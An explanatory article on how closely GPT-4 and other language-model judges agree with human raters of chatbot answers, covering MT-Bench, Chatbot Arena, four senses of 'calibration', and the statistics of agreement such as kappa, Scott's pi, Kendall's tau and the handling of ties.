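# How closely GPT-4's judgements of chatbot answers match human judgements, and what calibration changes

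## What happens when GPT-4 grades a chatbot, and what does calibration mean here?

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in March 2023. It can grade the answers of other chatbots. A researcher puts a question and one or two answers into a prompt, asks for a score or a preference, and records the reply. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" and the grading model the judge. Its main appeal is its low cost. For one set of 80 comparisons, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, put the cost at $30 for a human annotator and $2 for GPT-4.

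In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's judgements could replace human ones. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is about as often as people agreed with one another. In much of the later work, researchers try to explain, qualify or raise that figure, often under the name "calibration", which refers to four different procedures in this literature.

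### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a response to "write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii", because there is no single correct post to check against. The older automatic scores, BLEU (devised for machine translation) and ROUGE (devised for summaries), count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. A good post about volcanoes would score badly against a reference about beaches, while a clumsy post that reused the reference's phrases would score well. Zheng and colleagues call such scores ineffective for open questions. The same problem arises at every turn of a dialogue. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* that many replies can be appropriate in a conversation, so word overlap may track human opinion poorly.

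Tests with fixed answers are easy to mark, but they leave out much of what users care about. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA scored 47.0% and Vicuna scored 52.1%. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open questions out of 10, LLaMA averaged 2.61 and Vicuna averaged 6.39. A smaller LLaMA model gained even less on MMLU (from 35.2% to 37.3%) after training on only 3,000 conversations, yet its average grade from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95. These results show that GPT-4's grades measure something MMLU does not, but human votes are needed to tell whether people value it.

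### Three ways of asking for a verdict

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question with two answers and names the better answer or declares a tie. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, to give a short explanation, and to finish with a code for A, B or tie. In one of their examples, the user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats several times that the money supply will increase, while Vicuna-13B discusses interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 criticises LLaMA's answer as repetitive and prefers Vicuna's as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

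Single-answer grading uses almost the same instructions, but the judge receives one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Researchers can turn these scores into pairwise results by counting the higher score as a win and equal scores as a tie. Grading scales better to many chatbots because it takes one pass per chatbot, whereas comparing every pair among *n* chatbots takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 match-ups, which is 15 for six chatbots and 190 for twenty. But a ten-point scale may hide small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

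Some studies mix single-answer grading with pairwise comparison. Wang and colleagues, using a prompt from the Vicuna project, gave GPT-4 both answers together and had it score each from 1 to 10. The output looks like single-answer grading, but the order of the answers can affect the scores, as in a pairwise comparison.

Grading against a reference answer adds a worked solution to the prompt, which helps most with mathematics and reasoning. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 solved this correctly when given only the question, but when it had to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct and gave faulty arithmetic to support it. To fix this, they had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and pasted that solution into the grading prompt.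 Because the reference is GPT-4's own work, the grading prompt will contain a wrong solution whenever GPT-4 cannot solve the problem.

### The questions, and the people who vote on the answers

Three sources of questions recur throughout this research, and all three come from LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities that also trained Vicuna.

The oldest is the set of 80 Vicuna questions. LMSYS's *Vicuna*, a blog post from March 2023, introduced the chatbot. To show quickly how good it was, the team had GPT-4 generate questions, picked ten in each of eight categories (including role-play, coding and mathematics, and rough numerical estimation), and had GPT-4 score the answers out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and observed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. No human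 graded those answers for the post. Wang and colleagues later supplied human labels for the comparison between ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Three of the paper's authors, all familiar with AI research, independently marked each of the 80 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss, with the answers in random order. They spent about three minutes on each pair, and the majority opinion became the final label.

MT-Bench followed in June 2023. It too has 80 questions in eight categories, but Zheng and colleagues wrote these by hand. Each question has two turns. For example, after the Hawaii blog post, the user asks the chatbot to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The categories are writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Six models answered, from LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4 itself. The human verdicts came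 from 58 people, mostly graduate students at more than ten universities, whom Zheng and colleagues count as experts. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions, about $35 an hour, and cast some 3,000 votes. Some of the researchers voted too, and the paper reports their votes separately. The paid annotators read instructions very close to GPT-4's prompt, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the annotators and GPT-4 worked from the same criteria, but this also means the votes reflect those criteria more than the annotators' unprompted taste.

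In Chatbot Arena, the voters supply the questions. A visitor to the website types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, and may continue the conversation. The visitor then votes for either model, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from the first 30,000, and the sample came from 2,114 different IP addresses. Nobody paid these voters or checked their expertise, and they judged by personal preference. GPT-4's judging prompt has no "both are bad" option, and when Zheng and colleagues trained a small judge of their own on Arena votes, they counted "both are bad" votes as ties.

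The Arena began as a research project. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes and found that crowd verdicts agreed well with those of expert raters. A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over three million. The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is now a business with annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

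*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that the standards behind such votes have risen. Its argument relies on the fact that many Arena models are fixed versions, which a changing public judges repeatedly over many months. If standards have risen, a judge that matched the voters of 2023 might match those of 2026 less well, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

### Four things called calibration

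Calibrating an instrument usually means adjusting it against a known standard. For language-model judges, the word covers four procedures that change different quantities, so a study can report a successful calibration without any change in how well the judge agrees with humans on individual answers.

Procedural calibration changes how the researcher asks the model for a judgement. Wang and colleagues used "calibration" in this sense. They had GPT-4 write out its reasons before its scores, sampled several such evaluations, ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, and passed the least stable cases to human annotators. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a more recent variant, which places an already scored example from the same category in the prompt to give the judge a fixed point on its scale. Procedural calibration can change the verdict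 on an individual answer, which can raise or lower agreement with people. It cannot by itself show how the judge's scale lines up with the human one, because it uses no human labels except in the cases sent to annotators.

Score calibration leaves the judge alone and converts its scores afterwards. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes the idea as a lightweight mapping from raw judge scores to human-aligned ones, which the researcher learns from a small set of answers with human labels. If the judge tends to give 8 where people give 6, the mapping turns 8 into 6. What counts as success depends on the aim, and Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, separates three: recovering the average human score, getting each item right, and reproducing the overall spread of human scores. Züfle and colleagues restrict themselves to mappings of the form

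*t*(*c*) = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*c*, with *θ*₁ > 0,

where *c* is the judge's raw score, *θ*₀ shifts the scale and *θ*₁ stretches or shrinks it. Because *θ*₁ is positive, a higher raw score always becomes a higher converted score. Score calibration of this kind can correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict, but it cannot change which of two answers comes out ahead.

Confidence calibration concerns the probability that a judge attaches to its verdict. A judge is well calibrated in this sense if people agree with 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. Getting these probabilities right does not change the verdicts, but it can help a researcher decide which ones to trust and which to pass to a person.

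Estimate correction can correct an average or a win rate, but it does not identify which individual verdicts were wrong. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the answers that people would approve and 20% of those that people would reject. If people would approve half of a chatbot's answers, the judge will approve 55% of them. A researcher who has measured both error rates on a human-labelled sample can work backwards from 55% to 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on this principle and adds confidence intervals that allow for the limited size of the labelled sample.

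### Which GPT-4?

"GPT-4" in a study's title may mean any of several models. OpenAI sells access through a programming interface (API) and identifies each fixed version, or snapshot, by a date. For example, gpt-4-0314 is the version of 14 March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo followed in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. These are different models and may grade the same answers differently. OpenAI has withdrawn most of them. Its *Deprecations* page lists closing dates in March and October 2026 for the older snapshots. Of the versions in the table below, only the last two are still on OpenAI's current list of upcoming shutdowns.

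| Family | Snapshot | Closing date in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 |
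| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |

Most researchers can no longer use the judge behind the 2023 results, although OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Zheng and colleagues warned that their worked examples, which came from gpt-4-0314, might not be fully reproducible with later versions. In other studies, the version is uncertain. Wang and colleagues specified the exact ChatGPT snapshot they used but named their other judge only as "gpt-4". OpenAI could point that label at a newer snapshot, and by 2026 it pointed at the one from June 2023.

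Replacing the judge does not solve this, because a new model scores on its own scale. Züfle and colleagues point out that a new judge's conversation scores are not soundly comparable with scores from people or earlier judges. Vicuna-13B's 6.39 on MT-Bench came from the GPT-4 of 2023, so to compare it fairly with a current chatbot, a researcher would have to grade both chatbots' answers with the same judge. Anyone can still test a newer judge against the human judgements, because Zheng and colleagues published their questions and expert votes along with 30,000 Arena conversations, and Wang and colleagues released their annotations. Such a test cannot show whether an odd result from 2023 came from the prompt, chance or the particular snapshot of GPT-4, because it measures only the newer judge.

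## How is agreement between a judge and people measured?

Researchers have the judge and a group of people assess the same answers, then measure how closely their assessments match. The result depends heavily on the measure. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked people and several language models to rate, from 1 to 3, how well the parts of a summary fitted together. Claude 2.1 gave the same rating as the people 79% of the time. On the same ratings, Cohen's kappa was 0.41 and Spearman's rho was 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 when the researchers treated the ratings as unordered labels and 0.60 when they treated them as steps on a scale.

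### Agreement rates and ties

The agreement rate is the simplest of these measures:

agreement rate = items on which both raters gave the same verdict ÷ all items compared

Zheng and colleagues define agreement between two types of rater as the probability that a randomly chosen rater of each type will give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. If both raters are human, they must be different people. The measure doesn't account for how far apart two verdicts are, or how often they would match by chance.

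It also depends on what the researcher does with ties. Suppose people and a judge compare chatbots A and B on 100 questions:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge calls a tie | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| People call a tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| People prefer B | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 43 | 14 | 43 | 100 |

The verdicts match in 30 + 4 + 30 = 64 of the 100 pairs, so the agreement rate is 64%. The same verdicts give a higher rate if the researcher leaves out ties. Without the 20 pairs that people called a tie, the verdicts match in 60 of 80 pairs, or 75%. Without the ten further pairs that only the judge called a tie, they match in 60 of 70, or 86%.

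Zheng and colleagues report agreement both with ties counted and with only non-tied votes. They put the agreement between two judges choosing at random at 33% with ties and 50% without. In their comparison of GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with people's on first-turn MT-Bench answers, dropping ties cuts the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. Some of GPT-4's ties differ from a person's because the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers.

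Real data show increases of similar size. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of an emotional-support system, compares three language-model judges with one another. Excluding ties raises agreement within the three pairs of judges from 66% to 82%, 71% to 86% and 76% to 91%.

Dropping the judge's ties can raise the agreement rate of a judge that avoids hard cases. A judge that named a winner only in the ten most obvious pairs and called the rest ties could reach 100% agreement. An agreement rate that excludes ties therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many pairs remain.

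### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, multiply the two raters' frequencies for each label and add up the products. In the table above, people choose A, tie and B in 40%, 20% and 40% of pairs, and the judge in 43%, 14% and 43%. So

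*p*ₑ = 0.40 × 0.43 + 0.20 × 0.14 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.372

*κ* = (0.64 − 0.372) / (1 − 0.372) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Kappa changes with the treatment of ties too:

| Pairs included | Number | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 64% | 0.43 |
| People named a winner | 80 | 75% | 0.56 |
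| Both named a winner | 70 | 86% | 0.71 |

An agreement rate should be compared only with a kappa from the same row. The gap between 75% and 0.43 is 32 points, but it is only 19 when both measures use the same 80 pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports gaps of about 34 to 41 points for 21 judges on MT-Bench. It leaves human ties out of the agreement rate but seems to keep them in kappa, so part of each gap comes from handling ties differently.

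### Comparing scores

In single-answer grading, if a person gives an answer 7 out of 10, a judge's score of 8 is a smaller error than a score of 2, but the agreement rate and ordinary kappa count both as disagreements. Several other measures use the size or order of the scores. In the formulas below, *h* is the human score, *j* is the judge's score and *n* is the number of answers.

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, in points on the scale:

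MAE = Σ|*j* − *h*| / *n*

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other, with *h̄* and *j̄* as the two averages:

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*j* − *j̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*j* − *j̄*)²]

Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks instead of scores. If no two answers share a rank, and *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks, it simplifies to

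*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of answers and counts the pairs that the judge and people put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*):

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for equal scores, which are common when a judge uses only a few points on its scale.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

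*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. Any mismatch between unordered labels counts as 1, while a mismatch between scores usually counts as their squared difference. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses weighted kappa with squared distances, so a miss by two steps counts four times as much as a miss by one.

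Suppose people score four answers 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. A lenient judge scores them 5, 7, 8 and 10, always two points higher. Another judge scores them 3, 6, 5 and 8, which matches people's scores for the first and last answers but reverses the order of the middle two.

| Measure | Lenient judge | Judge that reverses the middle pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.80 |
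| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Agreement rate | 0% | 50% |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, squared distances | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Alpha, squared differences | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |

The lenient judge does better than the other judge on all three correlations but worse on every other measure. It is perfect for picking the best answer, but it would mislead a researcher who used it to report an average score or apply a pass mark, unless the researcher knew about the two extra points and subtracted them.

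A low mean absolute error can also be misleading. A judge that gave all four answers 5.5 would be off by 1.5 points on average, less than the lenient judge, but its scores would not show which answers were better.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotators on whether answers matched a reference. Thirty-six of the judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. But nine of those 36 failed a second test, because their kappa with the individual annotators was more than one standard deviation below the annotators' kappa with one another.

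### Single answers and whole chatbots

All these figures measure agreement on individual answers, known as the item level. Many researchers instead want a judge to find out which chatbot is better overall. At this system level, errors can cancel out. In the table of 100 pairs, the judge and people disagree on 36, but both give chatbot A a win rate of exactly 50% if a tie counts as half a win.

Whether a judge's errors cancel out depends on which answers it gets wrong. Suppose people approve 80 of 100 answers from chatbot X, 60 of 100 from Y and 40 of 100 from Z. An erratic judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong for each chatbot, on good and bad answers alike. A biased judge is right about every answer from Y and Z but rejects 30 good answers from X.

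| | People approve | Erratic judge approves (on average) | Biased judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 80 | 62 | 50 |
| Chatbot Y | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Chatbot Z | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| Agreement with people | | 70% | 90% |

The erratic judge ranks the chatbots correctly, while the biased judge wrongly puts Y above X even though it agrees with people far more often. But the erratic judge shrinks the gaps between the chatbots from 20 points to 8, so a researcher would need more answers to be confident of the order.

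Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, looked for such biases in 48 judges: ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight models built to score answers. The judges scored 63 chatbots' answers to 500 questions, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge's ranking reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. One snapshot of GPT-4 stood 27th in the human ranking, but the median rank the judges gave it was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from chatbot to chatbot tended to produce rankings that agreed less with the Arena's (a correlation of −0.56). The Arena votes were on different questions from the ones the judges saw, which may explain some of the mismatch.

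Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed that difficulty by giving five recent judges the same answers that Arena visitors had voted on. They used 4,000 votes covering nine chatbots, and the median judge's kappa was only 0.22. Their treatment of ties lowers this figure somewhat, because they excluded human ties but kept the judges' ties, which could therefore never match a vote. If the votes split evenly between left and right, dropping the judges' ties would raise the median only to about 0.28.

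The rankings varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 and a tau of 0.89, which means it put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the voters. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 21 pairs in the same order. Before collecting the results, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but the actual median was 0.67. A judge that agrees only modestly with people on single answers can therefore still rank chatbots well, but a researcher cannot assume that it will.

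Collecting more verdicts does not always help. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of chatbots between which voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters' preference in 22 of them. Luna did not reliably match it in 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts. Averaging removes random errors but not a consistent preference for the wrong chatbot. However, the tau values are imprecise because there were only nine chatbots, and each judge's tau was also compatible with random errors.

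Two judges can also produce similar rankings while often disagreeing on individual comparisons. In *Before the Action* (2026), two language-model judges agreed on 63% to 68% of comparisons and still produced nearly the same leaderboard. Their similar rankings could still reflect a shared bias that people do not have.

### The dispute over kappa

Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it can change even when the judge is just as good at telling the answers people approve from those they reject. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the answers people approve and rejects 90% of those they reject. If people approve half of all answers, the agreement rate is 90% and kappa is 0.80. If people approve 95% of answers, the agreement rate is still 90%, but kappa falls to 0.43 because two raters who approve most answers would often agree by chance.

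The agreement rate also has a flaw in the second case. A judge that approved every answer without reading any would agree with people 95% of the time, more often than the competent judge, though its kappa would be 0.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but slightly below 0 on two rare types. The study attributes the low values to that rarity. But a kappa below 0 also means that the judge and the annotators flagged the same cases less often than expected by chance, which for rare violations is almost never. The agreement rate was high because they agreed on the many cases without a violation.

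*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its human labels are skewed by design, and instead reports the agreement rate, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, so it ranks judges as the agreement rate does. AC1's chance term shrinks as one label becomes dominant. In the example with 95% approval, both measures rank the judge that approves everything (PABAK 0.90, AC1 0.95) above the competent one (0.80 and 0.88). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and the agreement rate together, which seems safer because readers can see when they diverge.

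Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, would replace kappa with Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of positive cases the judge catches − share of negative cases it wrongly flags

However many answers people approve, *J* is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the competent judge and 0 for the judge that approves everything. Balanced accuracy, (*J* + 1)/2, rescales *J* so that guessing scores 0.5. A judge also multiplies the difference between two chatbots by *J*. The erratic judge above has a *J* of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so it turned a gap of 20 points into one of 8. Balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking models in 75.2% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, while the plain agreement rate did so in 67.5%.

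Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the human label is the truth. Treating the label as the truth makes more sense when people decide whether an answer breaks a stated rule than when they choose between two travel posts, where a vote may record one person's taste. The shrinking rule also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every chatbot, but the biased judge's error rate varies between chatbots.

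Scott's pi addresses a different complaint. It uses the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement from the two raters' combined label frequencies:

*π* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = Σ[(*h*ₖ + *j*ₖ)/2]²

Here *h*ₖ and *j*ₖ are the shares of items to which people and the judge give label *k*. Suppose people approve 50 of 100 answers. A lenient judge approves those 50 and 30 others, while a balanced judge approves 35 of those 50 and 15 others. Both judges agree with people on 70% of answers and have a kappa of 0.40, but pi is 0.40 for the balanced judge and 0.34 for the lenient one.

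Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi in *Judging the Judges* because, they argue, kappa adjusts for differences between the raters' average verdicts, which are part of what a researcher wants to measure. Their judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Human annotators had agreed almost perfectly on this task, so disagreement between a judge and the annotators would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Some judges with agreement rates above 90% gave a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human score. When pi was above 0.80, the difference was at most about five points.

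These results support using a chance-corrected measure instead of the bare agreement rate, but they are weaker evidence for choosing between pi and kappa. The paper's appendix defines Scott's pi correctly in one place, but its formula for pi with two labels uses the chance term from Cohen's kappa, so it is unclear which measure the figures represent. The two are often close. For the 100 pairs above, kappa, pi and alpha for unordered labels all round to 0.43. Skewed labels also affect pi, which falls to 0.42 in the example with 95% approval.

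A judge can rank models well without a high pi. A simple program that searched each answer for the reference text had a pi of 0.64, far below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.87, but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

The choice between kappa and pi matters less for pairwise comparison than for pass-or-fail grading, where one label may dominate. If the order of the answers is random and the researcher drops ties, A and B each win about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and kappa and pi are both roughly 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement.

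### Choosing a measure

A researcher can start from the decision that the judge will support:

| Practical question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the judge choose the same answer as a person? | Agreement rate and kappa | Treatment of ties, number of pairs left |
| Will it give the same score? | Mean absolute error, weighted kappa | The scale, and whether the judge is too high or too low on average |
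| Will it put answers in the same order? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau across answers | How often the judge gives equal scores |
| Will it rank chatbots as people do? | Kendall's tau across chatbots | Number of chatbots, bias towards each one |
| Will it catch rare bad answers? | Youden's *J* and its two components | Number of bad answers in the sample |
| Do several raters agree as a group? | Krippendorff's alpha | How it counts disagreements |

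Some studies need more than one measure. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) validated a judge of German law exams with a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60, and also used Spearman's rho and the mean absolute error. One measure would not have been enough, because an exam marker has to rank candidates, score them and decide who passes.

Verbal labels for these values should be used with care. Han, Titericz and colleagues use a common scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, that calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". By that scale, the 100 pairs above show moderate agreement with ties and substantial agreement without them. A better benchmark is how well people agree with one another on the same items and under the same convention. However, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when human raters disagree, comparing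 a judge with their pooled label can make the judge appear to match or surpass people.

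## How often did GPT-4 side with people when comparing two answers?

On first-turn MT-Bench answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a human expert in 66% of comparisons when ties were counted and 85% when they were excluded. Zheng and colleagues base the "over 80%" in their abstract on the 85% figure, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which announced the publication of the votes, repeats the claim. Neither passage mentions that the figure excludes ties.

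### The MT-Bench votes

GPT-4 judged every pairing of the six chatbots, while each of the 58 experts judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions. The table gives the agreement rates, with the number of compared votes in brackets.

| | First turn, ties counted | First turn, no ties | Second turn, ties counted | Second turn, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
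| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a person | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) | 59% (1,285) | 84% (776) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |

The 85% for first turns rests on only 64% of the votes. In the other 484, GPT-4, the person or both called a tie. The published percentages are rounded, but they allow an approximate breakdown of all the first-turn comparisons:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
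|---|---|---|
| Both name the same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One names a winner, the other calls a tie | 24% | 24% |
| They name opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and the experts picked opposite winners in only about one comparison in ten. It was more than twice as common for one to call a tie and the other to pick a winner. Some of these mismatches came from the rules of the experiment. People were asked on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, whereas GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts all counted as ties. Single-answer grading produced even more ties because two answers often received the same score, which lowered its agreement to 60%.

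GPT-4's lead over the human baseline is small. With ties counted, it was three points ahead on first turns and one point behind on second turns, but the samples are too small to establish such differences reliably. Without ties, it was three or four points ahead on both turns.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than a person's. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on every question. Two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues warn that this may make the human baseline low, so they also compared GPT-4 and individual experts with the majority vote. Without ties, GPT-4 matched the first-turn majority in 85% of cases and the experts in 90%. With ties, the figures were 67% and 81%. The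 experts had an advantage because each one's own vote counted towards the majority.

GPT-4 agreed even more often with the researchers, who had also cast some votes. Excluding ties, it matched them in 92% of 201 first-turn votes and 88% of 205 second-turn votes. The researchers had designed the judging prompt, so they may have applied its criteria more faithfully than the paid experts did.

### Weaker judges scored almost as well without ties

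Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, adding GPT-3.5 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude as judges. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, no ties | Votes left without ties | Same winner as the voter, share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 55% |
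| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 42% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 40% |

Without ties, the three judges' scores are within four points of one another. But GPT-4's score is based on 63% of the votes, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude are based on about half. GPT-3.5 and Claude changed their verdicts more often when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so more of their verdicts became ties. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the other judges performed well when they named a winner, but that GPT-4 named one far more often.

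On first turns in MT-Bench, Claude agreed with the experts 85% of the time without ties, the same rate as GPT-4, but on 648 votes instead of 859. With ties counted, Claude's agreement fell to 54%. A version of the small Vicuna-13B model that the researchers had trained on 20,000 Arena votes agreed with Arena voters 85.5% of the time without ties and 56.8% with them. So even in 2023, GPT-4 was not the only model to reach about 85% agreement without ties.

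### Close contests and easy ones

Agreement also varied widely around the average and was higher for easier comparisons. When Zheng and colleagues calculated it separately for each pair of chatbots, excluding ties, it ranged from about 70% for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

The overall figure depends on which chatbots are compared, and the six in MT-Bench differed widely in ability. If half of the comparisons were easy, with 98% agreement, and half were close, with 70%, the average would be 84%. A researcher testing whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the last should expect agreement nearer to 70%. Without ties, that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.40.

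Even the 70% figure leaves out many of the hardest cases because it excludes ties, which include comparisons where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Such changes were much more common in close contests in a separate test, where GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude.

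### Showing people GPT-4's reasons

When an expert's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the expert was shown GPT-4's written judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts found the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In 41% they found it reasonable but kept their vote, and in the remaining 25% they called it wrong.

In one example, the user asked for four catchy and scientifically accurate headlines about bio-energy that also addressed its ethical dilemmas. The expert preferred a set that ignored the ethics. GPT-4 favoured the other set and cited this omission. The expert may have missed part of the request, and a reminder could have corrected a real mistake.

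The responses suggest that both verdicts were defensible in many of the disagreements. GPT-4 and the experts picked opposite winners in 15% of the comparisons without ties. If the experts had reversed 34% of those votes, agreement would have risen from 85% to about 90%.

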